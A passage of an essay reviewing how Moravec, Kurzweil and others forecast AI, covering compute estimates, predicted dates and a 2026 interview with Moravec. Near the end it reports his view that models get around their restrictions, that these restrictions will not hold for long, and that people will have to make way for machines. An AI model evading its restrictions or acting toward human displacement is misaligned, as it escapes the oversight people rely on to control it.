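Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on the brain's efficiency, defends Moravec. He thinks evolution brought brains close to the practical limits of efficient computing, so a machine with similar abilities should need a similar amount of computation. He credits Moravec's side with predicting that progress would follow smoothly from Moore's law and that AI would resemble the brain. He considers language models much more humanlike than the coldly logical planners Yudkowsky had in mind. They learn by prediction,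 as parts of the brain seem to, and they pick up human biases.

Some of this is persuasive, because nobody has yet built a mind on much less computing than a brain uses, and the largest models have probably used more than a brain does in a lifetime. Cannell's estimate therefore has the better record so far. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who was talking about builders with far better understanding than anyone has now.

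Cannell's claim about Moore's law is weaker. Progress in the 2020s was fairly smooth, but mostly because spending rose smoothly, and a forecaster relying on Moore's law alone would have expected a small fraction of that progress. He also listed trouble with arithmetic among the models' humanlike failings, which no longer describes models that prove famous theorems.

### The dates and the route

It is too early to tell whether either forecaster got the date right. Moravec expected human-level machines between 2028 and 2040, depending on the passage, and Kurzweil expects them in 2029.

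Recent forecasting errors make the early dates easier to believe. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts expected somewhat slower progress. Todd's own forecast, from March 2025, was also too slow, while the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. But these were short-range forecasts of test scores and similar measures, and progress could still slow before machines can do the rest of what people do.

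If the dates turn out right, the forecasters' reasoning will still have been partly wrong. Kurzweil was counting on brain scans to guide the design of AI. Moravec expected robots to master perception and movement before they could reason, but language models learned to reason first, without bodies.

Moravec has now given his own verdict, after avoiding publicity for nearly two decades. He agreed to see a journalist in April 2026, and Gwern, who prepared questions for the meeting, expected *New York* magazine to publish the result. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives a long account of an interview held that month at his Pennsylvania home.

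By that account, Moravec, who is 77, thinks AI has broadly developed as he predicted and doesn't have much further to go. He attributes some of his success as a forecaster to luck. He spends a good part of his day talking to ChatGPT about nuclear power, starship designs and the future of AI.

Moravec had imagined an advanced mind as a set of modules that engineers would design and program for particular abilities. In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton was developing neural networks down the corridor from him at Carnegie Mellon, but Moravec didn't take them seriously. He thought they copied the outward form of something nobody understood, like islanders building a control tower out of bamboo and waiting for aeroplanes. He was astonished when neural networks led to a machine that could pass for a person in conversation.

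McCarthy had made much the same objection to Moravec in 1976, doubting that more computing power would help people who lacked the right ideas. Moravec answered the objection for computing in general but then accepted it for neural networks, which later became the best evidence for his view.

The surprise has also changed what Moravec expects of the machines. When he wrote about robots as humanity's children, he assumed that people would write their motives line by line. Engineers can't do that with neural networks, which they train instead, and he has noticed that the models get around their restrictions. He doubts these will work for long, and he still thinks people will have to make way for the machines.
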